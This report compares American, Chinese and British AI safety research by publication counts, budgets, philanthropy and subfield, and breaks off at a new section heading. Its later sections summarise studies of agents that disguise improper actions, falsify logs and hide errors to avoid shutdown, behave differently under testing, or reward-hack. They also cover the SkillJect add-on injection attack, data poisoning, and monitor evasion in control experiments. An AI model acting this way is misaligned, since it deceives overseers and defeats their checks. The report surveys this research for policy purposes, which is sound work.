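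Concordia's count of Chinese safety papers on frontier models more than tripled in about two years, from nearly 15 a month in the six months before May 2024 to a reported 50 to 60 a month in the summer of 2026. ETO's broader count of Chinese safety research, growing at 36% a year, would not quite double in that time. Chinese frontier safety research therefore seems to be growing faster than Chinese safety research in general, but from a narrow base. *The State of AI Safety in China* attributed a substantial portion of the early papers to just 11 research groups.

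A falling American share of publications could also reflect secrecy. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) cites evidence that highly cited American AI researchers have been moving from universities to technology companies, and argues that their work is then less likely to appear in publication databases. Semafor similarly observed that after ChatGPT's release, large technology companies were publishing fewer papers and keeping most breakthroughs private. If safety researchers also moved to companies and published less, the United States could lose publication share without losing any knowledge. However, Chinese companies may have become more secretive too.

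### Safety as a part of each country's AI research

China publishes far more AI research than the United States but devotes a smaller share of it to safety. Each percentage below is a country's number of AI safety articles divided by its total number of AI articles, using ETO data for 2019–2024.

| Country | AI articles | Safety articles | Safety as a percentage of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% |
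| Germany | 66,723 | 2,588 | 3.9% |
| Canada | 44,181 | 1,486 | 3.4% |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2% |
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% |
| India | 186,797 | 2,327 | 1.2% |

Safety makes up about 3% of AI research worldwide, while ETO's two earlier editions put the share at 2%. According to Semafor, ETO found that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones in 2017–2021. The American share has therefore changed little since then, and the Chinese share is somewhat higher. With constant percentage growth, safety would have risen from about 0.9% of Chinese AI research in 2019 to 1.9% in 2024, and from about 4% to 5% of American AI research.

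China leads in AI research as a whole under fractional counting as well as full counting. Hung used fractional counting on a different set of AI papers and found that China produced nearly 36% of the world's AI publications in 2025, while the United States and the European Union together produced less than 25%. His 2025 figures are provisional.

The United States leads in safety articles because a larger share of its AI articles are about safety. It has only 0.57 times as many AI articles as China, but the proportion on safety is 3.1 times as high, so it has 1.7 times as many safety articles overall. China would have matched the American total if 2.6% of its AI articles had been about safety. At the American rate of 4.5%, it would have published about 20,800 safety articles, far more than the United States. China already has the AI researchers, so the American lead could disappear fairly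 quickly if Chinese funders or universities changed their priorities.

The same table makes the classifier's errors more worrying. In ETO's validation test, 27% of the papers counted as safety research were false positives. If that rate holds for the whole count and the false positives are a random sample of AI papers, 25% of them are Chinese and 14% are American. China's true share of safety research would then be 7.2% instead of 12%, since 0.73 × 7.2% + 0.27 × 25% is about 12%. The American share would be 23.6%, which is 3.3 times China's share instead of 1.7 times.

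This correction is probably too large. A classifier makes most of its mistakes on papers that resemble safety research, and countries that publish more safety research probably also publish more of those papers. False positives also can't explain most of China's growth, because Chinese safety articles increased by 365% while Chinese AI articles increased by 119%. But a modest error rate in the classifier could make the American lead look much smaller than it is.

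### Output per person

Adjusting for population shows whether a country publishes a lot of safety research only because it is large. The table uses rounded populations of 340 million for the United States, 1.41 billion for China, 69 million for the United Kingdom, 41 million for Canada, 27 million for Australia and 6 million for Singapore. The first two columns of figures use ETO's articles for 2019–2024, and the last uses Stanford HAI's conference papers for 2025.

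| Country | Safety articles per million people | Top-cited articles per million | Responsible-AI papers per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| China | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Canada | 36 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Australia | 44 | 8.5 | 3.1 |
| Singapore | at most 155 | 27.5 | 18.7 |

The United Kingdom and Canada publish about as much safety research per person as the United States, which leads them in total because it has more people. China has four times as many people as the United States but publishes about a seventh as much per person, so the American lead over China comes from higher output per person. In the 2025 conference count, China has twice as many papers in total, and the American advantage per person is only two to one.

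Singapore has more than five times as many top-cited safety articles per person as the United States. Nanyang Technological University contributed to 75 of the country's 165 articles. A city-state with strong universities will do well on this measure, and full counting may raise its figure further if many of its papers have foreign co-authors.

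## How much does each country spend on AI safety research?

Money for AI safety research comes from governments, philanthropists, frontier developers and the ordinary funders of university science. Government budgets are public. Foundations announce many of their grants, but estimates of their total giving are rough. A company's internal safety budget is private unless the company publishes it. Most individual university grants are public, but few are labeled as safety research, so anyone adding them up has to decide which projects count, as with papers.

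### Government institutes

In October 2025, Britain's science and technology department published plans to give the AI Security Institute £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). The institute's budget drops by 9% after the first year, even though DSIT's total research budget will grow faster than inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will be worth about £57 million in 2026/27 money. The institute's website gives its funding as £66 million "per financial year", which matches DSIT's plans only for 2025/26.

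The institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing equipment worth over £1.5 billion. Adding the £1.5 billion to its budget would be wrong, because it shares the machines with other users. But a laboratory without such access would have to pay for its computing time.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller and is part of a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the fiscal year from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and up to $10 million on expanding its AI work through CAISI, according to the text quoted by Federal Budget IQ. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which lawmakers asked for full funding, counts the $10 million as part of the $55 million. NIST's own figure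 for CAISI's budget, in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), is slightly higher, at $11.0 million. The administration's request for the following year would raise that to $28.0 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Congress had not yet decided on the request in June 2026, when Gates and Szakal presented these figures.

CAISI doesn't spend all of this on safety research. NIST (2026) lists CAISI's tasks as promoting American AI at home and abroad, tracking the competition with China, protecting American AI from adversaries and supporting secure deployment. With the larger budget, CAISI would lead American testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analyse Chinese frontier models.

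China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), has no budget to compare. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, called its emergence a "pivotal moment" for China's governance of frontier AI. But an October 2026 study by ChinaTalk describes it as a network of people who already worked for Tsinghua University and other institutions and started it without separate money or staff.

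The dollar amounts below assume $1.33 to the pound.

| Body | Period | Annual budget | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025/26 | £66 million | $88 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million | $80 million |
| US CAISI | October 2025 to September 2026 | $11 million | $11 million |
| US CAISI | October 2026 to September 2027 | $28 million (requested) | $28 million |
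| China's CnAISDA | | | |

Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union also have public bodies that work on AI safety, so the table isn't a world total.

The British institute costs $80 million a year, or $1.16 per inhabitant, while CAISI costs about 3 cents per inhabitant. Even with $28 million, CAISI would have about a third of the British institute's money. Institute budgets rank the United Kingdom above the United States, but ETO counts nearly five times as many safety papers from the United States as from the United Kingdom.

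### Grants that cross borders

The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on alignment. In a UK government press release for the project's launch in July 2025, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time". The project began with just over £15 million, and its funding had reached £27 million by February 2026.

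Much of that money comes from outside Britain. The funders listed in the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. British public bodies also contributed, including UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main research funder.

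The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which were in eight countries according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Fewer than one applicant in 13 succeeded, but most of the rejected proposals failed before the shortlist, when the institute judged them on criteria including relevance and feasibility. About three in five shortlisted teams received funding, so the low overall success rate may not mean that good ideas are going unfunded. The institute reports that the 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

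Some of the researchers funded by a British programme work in the United States. Economists at Yale and MIT will study which rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and a Stanford team will try to make the outcome of training more predictable. If the Yale and MIT economists publish a paper, it will count as American in a tally of papers by country, but the same work would count as British in a comparison of national budgets.

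Shared programmes also make it easy to count money twice. OpenAI's £5.6 million counts as both company spending and Alignment Project funding, and the universities that receive it will report it as research income. UKRI's contribution is also part of UKRI's budget. Adding the project's £27 million to the institute's £66 million would be a mistake, because the £27 million isn't an annual amount and the institute may have paid part of it from its own budget.

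A smaller British programme, the Challenge Fund, has £5 million for research on AI security, such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. The UK government capped each grant at £200,000, so spending the full amount would fund at least 25 projects.

### Ordinary university grants

Many safety papers are written without money from a safety programme, because a university pays the professor and a general research grant pays the students. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, or £400 million a year. The money is for AI in general, but UKRI's strategy includes explainable AI and "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which a person checks or approves what the machine does. Work in both areas could produce papers that count as safety research under ETO's broad definition.

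Safety makes up 3.2% of British AI articles in ETO's data. If it receives the same share of the £400 million, that is roughly £13 million a year, which would add about a fifth to the AI Security Institute's £60 million. The true amount could be several times larger or smaller, since a project on explainability may cost more or less than other AI research. Spending on frontier safety research alone would be lower.

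### American philanthropy

Philanthropists give far more than either government institute spends. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors spend between $250 million and $600 million a year on AI safety. The $350 million difference between those figures is more than three times the latest full-year budgets of the British and American institutes combined. The estimate also includes donors outside the United States, so it can't be used as an American total.

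Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a leading American funder that makes grants on behalf of wealthy donors. ChinaTalk expects its Project Tailwind, among other initiatives, to fund more ambitious safety work in the West. ChinaTalk also predicts that Western giving to AI safety will pass $1 billion in 2027, after Anthropic and OpenAI go public and their employees and investors have more money to give. Giving could fall short of that if donors choose other causes or the companies are worth less than expected.

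A private foundation's money is also hard to count as national capacity. The American government doesn't control it, and the foundation can fund a laboratory in London or Montreal as easily as one in Berkeley. The money may still strengthen American research more than any other country's, because many of the people and organisations that apply are American.

### Why China has few independent safety organisations

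Rich people in China could fund an AI safety field if they chose to. ChinaTalk cites Forbes's count of 539 billionaires in China, with $2.2 trillion between them, and 989 in the United States, with $8.4 trillion. American billionaires have about four times as much wealth, but American charities received about 27 times as much in donations in 2023 ($557 billion, compared with about $21 billion in China).

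China's Charity Law of 2016 explains part of this difference. It requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wanted private money for services such as schools and poverty relief, but it didn't want charities to become independent political organisations. In 2023 health received 37% of donations, education 25% and scientific research about 10%. Corruption scandals have also made people reluctant to give.

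Companies supplied 77% of Chinese donations that year and individuals 22%, compared with 7% and 67% in the United States. China's reliance on company donations probably makes it harder for an unfamiliar cause to find support there. A company has to think about its customers and regulators, while a wealthy individual can back a strange idea without persuading a board.

Foreign money can't easily fill the gap. Under the Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, a foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, of the British think tank ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits got 80–90% of their money from abroad before the law, and 80–90% from Chinese sources in the years after it. An American foundation that wanted to double China's safety research would therefore need the Chinese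 government's consent.

### What the Chinese state pays for

China's largest institutions doing AI safety research are state-owned or state-backed, and none of them works mainly on safety. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also trains general models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is a ministry's think tank. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database of Chinese frontier safety research, but it also develops a family of language models. Their total budgets therefore wouldn't show how much they spend on safety.

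Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Lab, also chairs the working group on AI safety in TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. ChinaTalk considers this group arguably the most consequential safety body in the country, although it has few positions. The group can affect how every Chinese developer behaves while spending very little, which is another reason spending may be a poor guide to influence.

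The state also funds safety research directly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #7* covered government funding for safety and alignment research. Chinese companies support university work on AI as well. NYU Shanghai's *2026 CAAI-Ant Group Research Fund (AGI Special Program)* advertises grants of 300,000 yuan, about $41,000, from a fund that the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence set up with the financial technology company Ant Group. The programme funds research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. A safety project might win a grant, but the whole fund shouldn't be counted as safety spending.

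ChinaTalk's main objection to this system is that the state chooses the questions. In the United States or Britain, a young researcher can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor any frontier developer takes seriously. Some now fairly mainstream ideas about AI risk began this way. A Chinese graduate with the same interest usually has to find an underfunded doctoral place or one of a handful of jobs. If ChinaTalk is right, Chinese researchers may do well on problems that officials already recognise but be slower to find new ones, even with a larger state budget.

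### Safety as a business

Some Chinese firms make money from AI safety because the law creates customers for them. A company must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. As ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* explains, the company has to submit a safety assessment of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. It must also show that its model answers or refuses test questions appropriately and doesn't refuse too many ordinary ones.

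A start-up with five employees faces the same requirements as Alibaba, so small companies pay for help. A ChinaTalk writer posed as a student entrepreneur and asked online vendors for prices. They quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan ($2,000 to $11,000) for full registration of a generative service. One promised a full refund if the regulator rejected the application. Some cities reward companies that register successfully, occasionally with millions of yuan, so the state may pay for part of the work.

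Larger firms test models as well as handling paperwork. RealAI sells tests in which its staff try to make a model misbehave. It also sells monitoring after release and publishes research on subjects including loss of control. BotSmart offers tests of a model's "ideological alignment", meaning agreement with the official line. The developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, has said it uses a service from the internet company NetEase to check its models for dangerous capabilities before release.

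BotSmart claims that China's AI safety market was worth 89 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in 2024 and will reach 242 billion yuan by 2028. That would make the market at least 20 times as large as Western safety philanthropy. ChinaTalk doubts the forecast, and an inconsistency in BotSmart's figures supports that doubt. BotSmart gives the growth rate as 22.3% a year, but growing from 89 billion to 242 billion yuan in four years requires 28%. Spending on registration help can account for only a small part of the market. China's public list has a little over 6,000 registrations, built up over several years. At 80,000 yuan each, they would total about 480 million yuan, or 0.5% of the market BotSmart claims for 2024 alone.

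Most of this business isn't research, and much of it isn't about keeping capable systems under control. Chinese regulators have focused on political and social content, such as whether a chatbot will discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Demand for deeper testing could grow if regulators hold companies liable for what their agents do. Western testing firms such as Haize Labs rely mostly on customers who buy voluntarily.

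### What developers spend on their own models

Frontier developers are likely to do much of the safety work that matters most for their own models, since they have the models and the computers. The cost of that work is hard to estimate, even from inside a company. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so an accountant could count all or none of the engineers' wages as safety spending.

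The number of safety researchers at a company can be a poor guide to how much it spends on safety. Seed, the AI research unit of TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, has formed a team for alignment and preparation against severe risks and is recruiting ten researchers for it, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Ten salaries are a small expense for ByteDance, but Seed also promised the team computing resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, which could cost far more. Some of the jobs are in San Jose, California, so part of ByteDance's safety spending will go to researchers in the United States.

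American developers can afford to spend more on safety research than Chinese developers. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If all eight companies spent the same percentage of their revenue on safety, OpenAI and Anthropic would spend about ten times as much as the other six. But companies with more revenue may not spend more on safety, because competition may push them to spend the money on better models instead.

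### How large are these sums?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Most of the money goes on data centres and their chips. The table compares this total with the AI safety spending for which annual figures exist.

| Source of safety money | Annual amount | Per $1,000 of the four companies' planned investment |
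|---|---|---|
| Western philanthropy (ChinaTalk's estimate) | $250–600 million | 34–83 cents |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025/26 | $88 million | 12 cents |
| US CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | $11 million | 1.5 cents |
| Total | $349–699 million | 48–96 cents |

These funders spend at most $1 on safety for every $1,000 that the four companies invest. But the comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because it includes some equipment that will run ordinary cloud services unrelated to frontier AI, and leaves out university grants and developers' own spending on safety. If the four companies used 1% of their new equipment for safety research, that share would be worth $7.25 billion, about ten times the highest total in the table.

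Public research budgets are a fairer comparison. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* describes an older joint statement that called on governments and leading developers to devote at least a third of their AI research funding to safety and governance. Britain's AI Security Institute and UKRI's AI programme together have about £460 million a year from 2026/27. If the institute's whole £60 million and £13 million of UKRI's money go to safety, the share is 16%. It is lower still if the total includes the £2 billion for computing capacity and up to £500 million for British AI companies in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Britain is therefore well short of a third, even with one of the better-funded safety institutes, although nobody has shown that a third is sufficient or necessary.

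### Does money widen the American lead?

The American lead over China in AI safety looks much larger in dedicated funding than in papers. Western philanthropists give hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while independent safety work in China has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk. For 2019–2024, ETO counted only 1.7 times as many safety articles from the United States as from China.

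Differences in wages account for some of the gap between the two measures. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher costs $400,000 a year in San Francisco and $100,000 in Beijing, including office space and equipment. Then $25 million in Beijing pays for as many researchers as $100 million in San Francisco. But 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so a Chinese team with low salaries may still struggle to get enough chips for an experiment on a large model.

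A bigger reason is that Chinese safety papers don't depend on safety philanthropy. China's annual output more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2024 with almost no philanthropic funding, because universities and state laboratories were already paying the authors. The dollar comparison leaves out those salaries, so it understates the Chinese effort by an unknown amount. It also understates the American effort, since American universities pay people who write safety papers too.

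Extra philanthropy may widen the lead mostly in work that paper counts miss, such as independent testing, training for newcomers, and research published in reports or blog posts. It can also fund someone to work on an unpopular question long enough to find out whether it matters. In China, such a person would need the state to take an interest, but the state could then move money quickly through existing laboratories.

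Much of the expected surge in American giving depends on the value of shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, so a fall in their value would reduce the donations. The surge would also make independent organisations that examine these companies' models more dependent on people who grew rich from the companies. The organisations' findings might still be sound, but a foreign government would have a reason to discount them.

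## How much of the research is about keeping control of advanced AI?

Only a small part of published AI safety research deals directly with keeping control of advanced AI. About 11% of frontier safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences do. The share is probably lower in ETO's national totals, which also include research on bias and other everyday faults.

### Two kinds of safety paper

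In a typical study of bias in credit scoring, researchers train a program on records of past loans and check how it treats people who would have repaid. If it approves 80% of the reliable borrowers in one group and 60% in another, they adjust the program until the gap narrows, then report how much less accurate it has become. This work can spare people real harm, but the program only turns an application into a score, and the bank can switch it off at any time. Even a complete solution to this kind of bias would teach researchers very little about controlling a system that can resist correction.

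A team at Fudan University in Shanghai built AutoControl Arena, software that creates test environments for AI agents. Files, databases and tools in these environments run as real code, while a language model writes the dialogue. According to Concordia AI's brief *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised improper actions as legitimate. If that pattern continues, a loss of control will be harder to notice as models improve.

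The brief also covers a study by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile. The researchers gave ten frontier models tasks that an agent could finish only by doing something malicious, and eight of the models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Agents that perceived a threat of shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Models with better reasoning misbehaved as much, but they broke rules openly and rationalised it instead of deceiving people. Because the tasks had no legitimate solution, these rates don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Unlike the credit-scoring study, though, this one bears directly on whether people can stop an AI system.

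The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main international review of the field, moved away from the broad definition of safety and covered only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. ETO's national totals therefore cover a wider body of research than the 2026 report.

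### What the conference papers study

In the classification of 55,794 conference papers, only nine papers from 2019 fall in the frontier safety class, or 0.3% of those accepted that year. The share was 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. In 2026 it reached 8.3%, or 999 papers, not including NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. More than 90% of the 2,328 safety papers date from 2024 or later.

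As with Concordia's database, some of this growth may come from researchers who switched to large models. The 2019 conferences had far more than nine papers on inputs that fool image classifiers, so the classification must have excluded most of those papers from the frontier class.

The table gives the usual meaning of each subfield.

| Subfield | What it studies | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
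| Interpretability | What happens inside a model | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Training a model towards intended behaviour | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Withstanding inputs that someone designed to mislead a model | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers against harmful use | 199 | 8.5% |
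| Scalable oversight | Checking work that is too long or hard for people to judge unaided | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether a model can do things such as help build weapons | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | Watching a running model for harmful behaviour | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks when several AI systems interact | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | Whether a model hides its aims or misleads people | 34 | 1.5% |
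| Agent foundations | The theory of systems that pursue goals | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | Preventing serious harm even from a model that works against its developers | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and how to prepare | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | Models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result | 5 | 0.2% |
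| Biorisk | Biological dangers from AI | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 2 | 0.1% |

The subfields closest to loss of control are scalable oversight, monitoring, scheming and deception, control, and model organisms. Together they have 265 papers, which is 11% of the safety papers and less than 0.5% of all papers the conferences accepted. Scalable oversight accounts for 164 of the 265.

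Nine papers are about control, the subfield that assumes a model may be trying to cause harm. In a control experiment, a weaker model that researchers trust might inspect everything a stronger model writes and send the most suspicious outputs to a person. The researchers tell the stronger model to slip something harmful past these checks and measure how often it succeeds.

The 11% figure may be too low, because the classification puts each paper in a single subfield. A study that looks for signs of lying in a model's internal activity could count only as interpretability. Adding all the interpretability and alignment-training papers would raise the share to 59%, but that is surely too high, because many interpretability papers explain how a model does some harmless task, and much alignment training simply makes chatbots more helpful.

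This work bears on control to the extent that it would help with a model that behaves well only while people are watching. Training that rewards good answers can't distinguish such a model from one with the intended goals, because both give the same answers. Interpretability might reveal the difference if researchers can recognise it inside the model.

Much of the growth has come from outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. The classification's creators found links to listed safety organisations or funders for five of the nine papers from 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. Researchers from the rest of machine learning may prefer problems that already have standard tests, which would help explain why adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards together have 783 papers while control has nine.

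Conference counts probably miss a larger share of control research than of other safety research. A detailed account of how one company's agent got around its restrictions can be important even if it isn't the kind of result a conference accepts. Surveys that look beyond conferences can miss such work too. Arb Research, which reviews technical safety work, tries to include early-stage ideas but admits that it mostly captures problems people can already write a paper about.

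A count that also included reports and blog posts might give the United States and Britain larger shares. When a safety institute opened at a leading Chinese university in 2026, the research presented there credited earlier work by Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Cognitive Revolution. All five are American or British, and they publish many of their findings outside the main conferences.

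### Do American and Chinese researchers study different things?

None of ETO, Concordia or the creators of the conference classification has sorted both countries' safety papers by subfield, so it is unclear whether American researchers devote more of their safety work to control than Chinese researchers do. The conference results for each paper are public, so someone could add the authors' countries and compare the two countries directly.

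In Concordia's 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, alignment was the most common research subject, and work on robustness was strong. Some alignment papers dealt with unlearning, which means making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers at Peking University worked on using weaker models to correct stronger ones, an early step towards scalable oversight. A group at Tianjin University tested models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness".

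The report found little Chinese research on the interpretability of frontier models, whereas interpretability is the largest subfield at the conferences. National priorities may differ less than this suggests, because Concordia's count excludes work on smaller models, which many interpretability researchers use. The conference papers also include some from China.

The mix of Chinese research has probably also changed since 2024. Concordia's database had over 700 papers by November 2025, and the 2024 report drew on only about 130 of them. Concordia's newsletters have since highlighted Chinese research on deception (*AI Safety in China #21*) and on the risk that agents copy themselves (*AI Safety in China #23*). In March 2026 Shanghai AI Lab published an interpretability paper on the origins of "moral indifference" in language models. The newsletters select only a few papers, so they show that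 Chinese researchers study these subjects but not how much of their work goes into them.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which also makes the comparison harder. Concordia uses "AI safety" to mean protecting people from harm that AI systems may cause, and "AI security" to mean protecting the systems from attack and theft. In *ChinAI #343*, Ding translates the term in the title of a Chinese report as "AI Safety/Security". A Chinese programme for AI *anquan* might therefore fund alignment research or better protection of a company's data.

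Many Chinese documents cover both near-term problems and loss of control. In 2026, TC260, the national standards committee, published a 90-page report on AI agents that lists 11 threats. It deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and agents that use tools without permission. But it also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help prevent a loss of control.

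Chinese institutions have often given loss of control a lower priority than more immediate problems. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, likewise describes regulators who focus on content and developers who treat safety as compliance. Since the state pays for much of China's safety research, these priorities probably influence what researchers study.

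China's priorities may be changing. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published test results only on the security of coding models and on hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). In February 2026 it added deception and loss of control to its testing framework, but according to *AI Safety in China #26* it was unclear when the academy would publish results on them. In September Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had also flagged the risk of losing control.

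### Safetywashing

A paper on the right subject may still contribute little to safety. Concordia tried to judge the quality of the 11 leading Chinese groups by their senior researchers' honours. In eight of them, at least one senior author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or ranked among the most-cited 2% in their field. These honours suggest the authors are good scientists, but people can earn them for research unrelated to safety.

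A better score on a safety test may not mean that a model is safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) with their general capabilities. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models scored higher. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains in capability as progress on safety.

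For example, a benchmark might use questions about common misconceptions to test whether a model is truthful. A larger model can answer more factual questions correctly, so it may score 80% where a smaller one scores 60%, even if nobody has found a way to make models more honest. A paper presenting a method that raised the smaller model's score to 80% would count as safety research, although the larger model would have reached that score without it.

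Safety improvements linked to greater capability can still be useful, since a model that understands instructions better will make fewer dangerous mistakes. But developers already have commercial reasons to make their models more capable, so publishing that kind of research adds little to a country's safety. Greater capability may even increase the risk of losing control. In the Fudan tests, for example, stronger agents concealed what they were doing.

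### Has anyone checked the results?

Independent checks of alignment research may be rare, but the evidence is limited. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers: four on learning from human feedback, three on red-teaming or safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim.

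Ten papers are too few to show how common such checks are. A random sample of ten would include none about 6% of the time if a quarter of all alignment papers had one, and about 35% of the time if a tenth did. Navaie's 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 27.8%. He coded every paper himself, and nobody has checked his results. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with a second coder, is under way.

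The test is also hard for a new paper to pass, because other researchers usually repeat an experiment after its publication, when the original paper can't cite their work. A result that ten laboratories later confirmed would still fail. The pilot had no comparison group from other areas of machine learning, so it can't show whether alignment research is worse in this respect.

The ten papers did better on other measures. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. But only one met Navaie's standard for transparency. If his findings hold in the larger study, they will weaken the case for using a country's total of alignment papers to measure reliable knowledge.

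### What can existing methods assure?

Current methods can find many faults in an AI system, but they can't show that a highly capable system will never cause a disaster. According to Navaie, most AI researchers only have to show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers need evidence that a system won't do something, even when a user tries to make it misbehave.

Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one task out of 100,000. A developer that tests it on 10,000 typical tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, it will cause about ten serious incidents a day. The developer would have to run about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure before release.

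Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie uses that target as an analogy but doesn't recommend it for AI, because engineers know much more about how aircraft fail, and how often, than they do about AI failures.

The calculation also assumes that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues reported that by February 2026 it had become more common for models to distinguish the two and to exploit loopholes in tests. They concluded that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, running 300,000 tests instead of 10,000 won't show how it behaves in ordinary use.

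Better training can't easily remove the problem, because developers have to turn what they want into a reward that a computer can calculate. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes a 2016 OpenAI experiment in which an agent learned to play a boat-racing game for points. The agent circled, hitting the same three targets, and outscored human players without finishing the race. Ten years later, researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team called such behaviour "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". If they are right, developers can make it rarer by improving the reward but can't expect to eliminate it.

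Tests are still useful when their results are uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies also published or updated plans for managing severe risks that year, although most such measures remain voluntary.

Safeguards can fail when an attacker hides a harmful instruction in something that looks ordinary. In an attack called SkillJect, researchers put malicious code in add-ons for coding agents and wrote innocent-looking instructions that led the agents to run it. The attack worked 95% of the time across four language models, compared with 11% for simpler attempts to insert malicious instructions. Attackers can also plant harmful examples in a model's training data. Some research suggests this takes relatively few resources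 regardless of the model's size, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

Another approach is to accept that agents will sometimes fail and try to limit the damage. Researchers at Tianjin University built AIR, a system that detects an agent's failures as they happen, guides the agent through containing and repairing the damage, and writes new rules to prevent a repeat. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports a success rate of over 90% at each stage.

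Developers can combine several such defences. If two monitors each miss 10% of failures independently, only 1% of failures will get past both. But a capable agent may be able to hide its actions from both monitors in the same way, and then the second monitor adds no protection.

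## Does safety research belong to the country that publishes it?

Counting papers by country shows where their authors worked, but not who owned the laboratory, where the researchers trained or who can use the findings. A country can therefore lead the count with the help of foreign researchers, and its rivals can use the results.

### Laboratories with foreign owners

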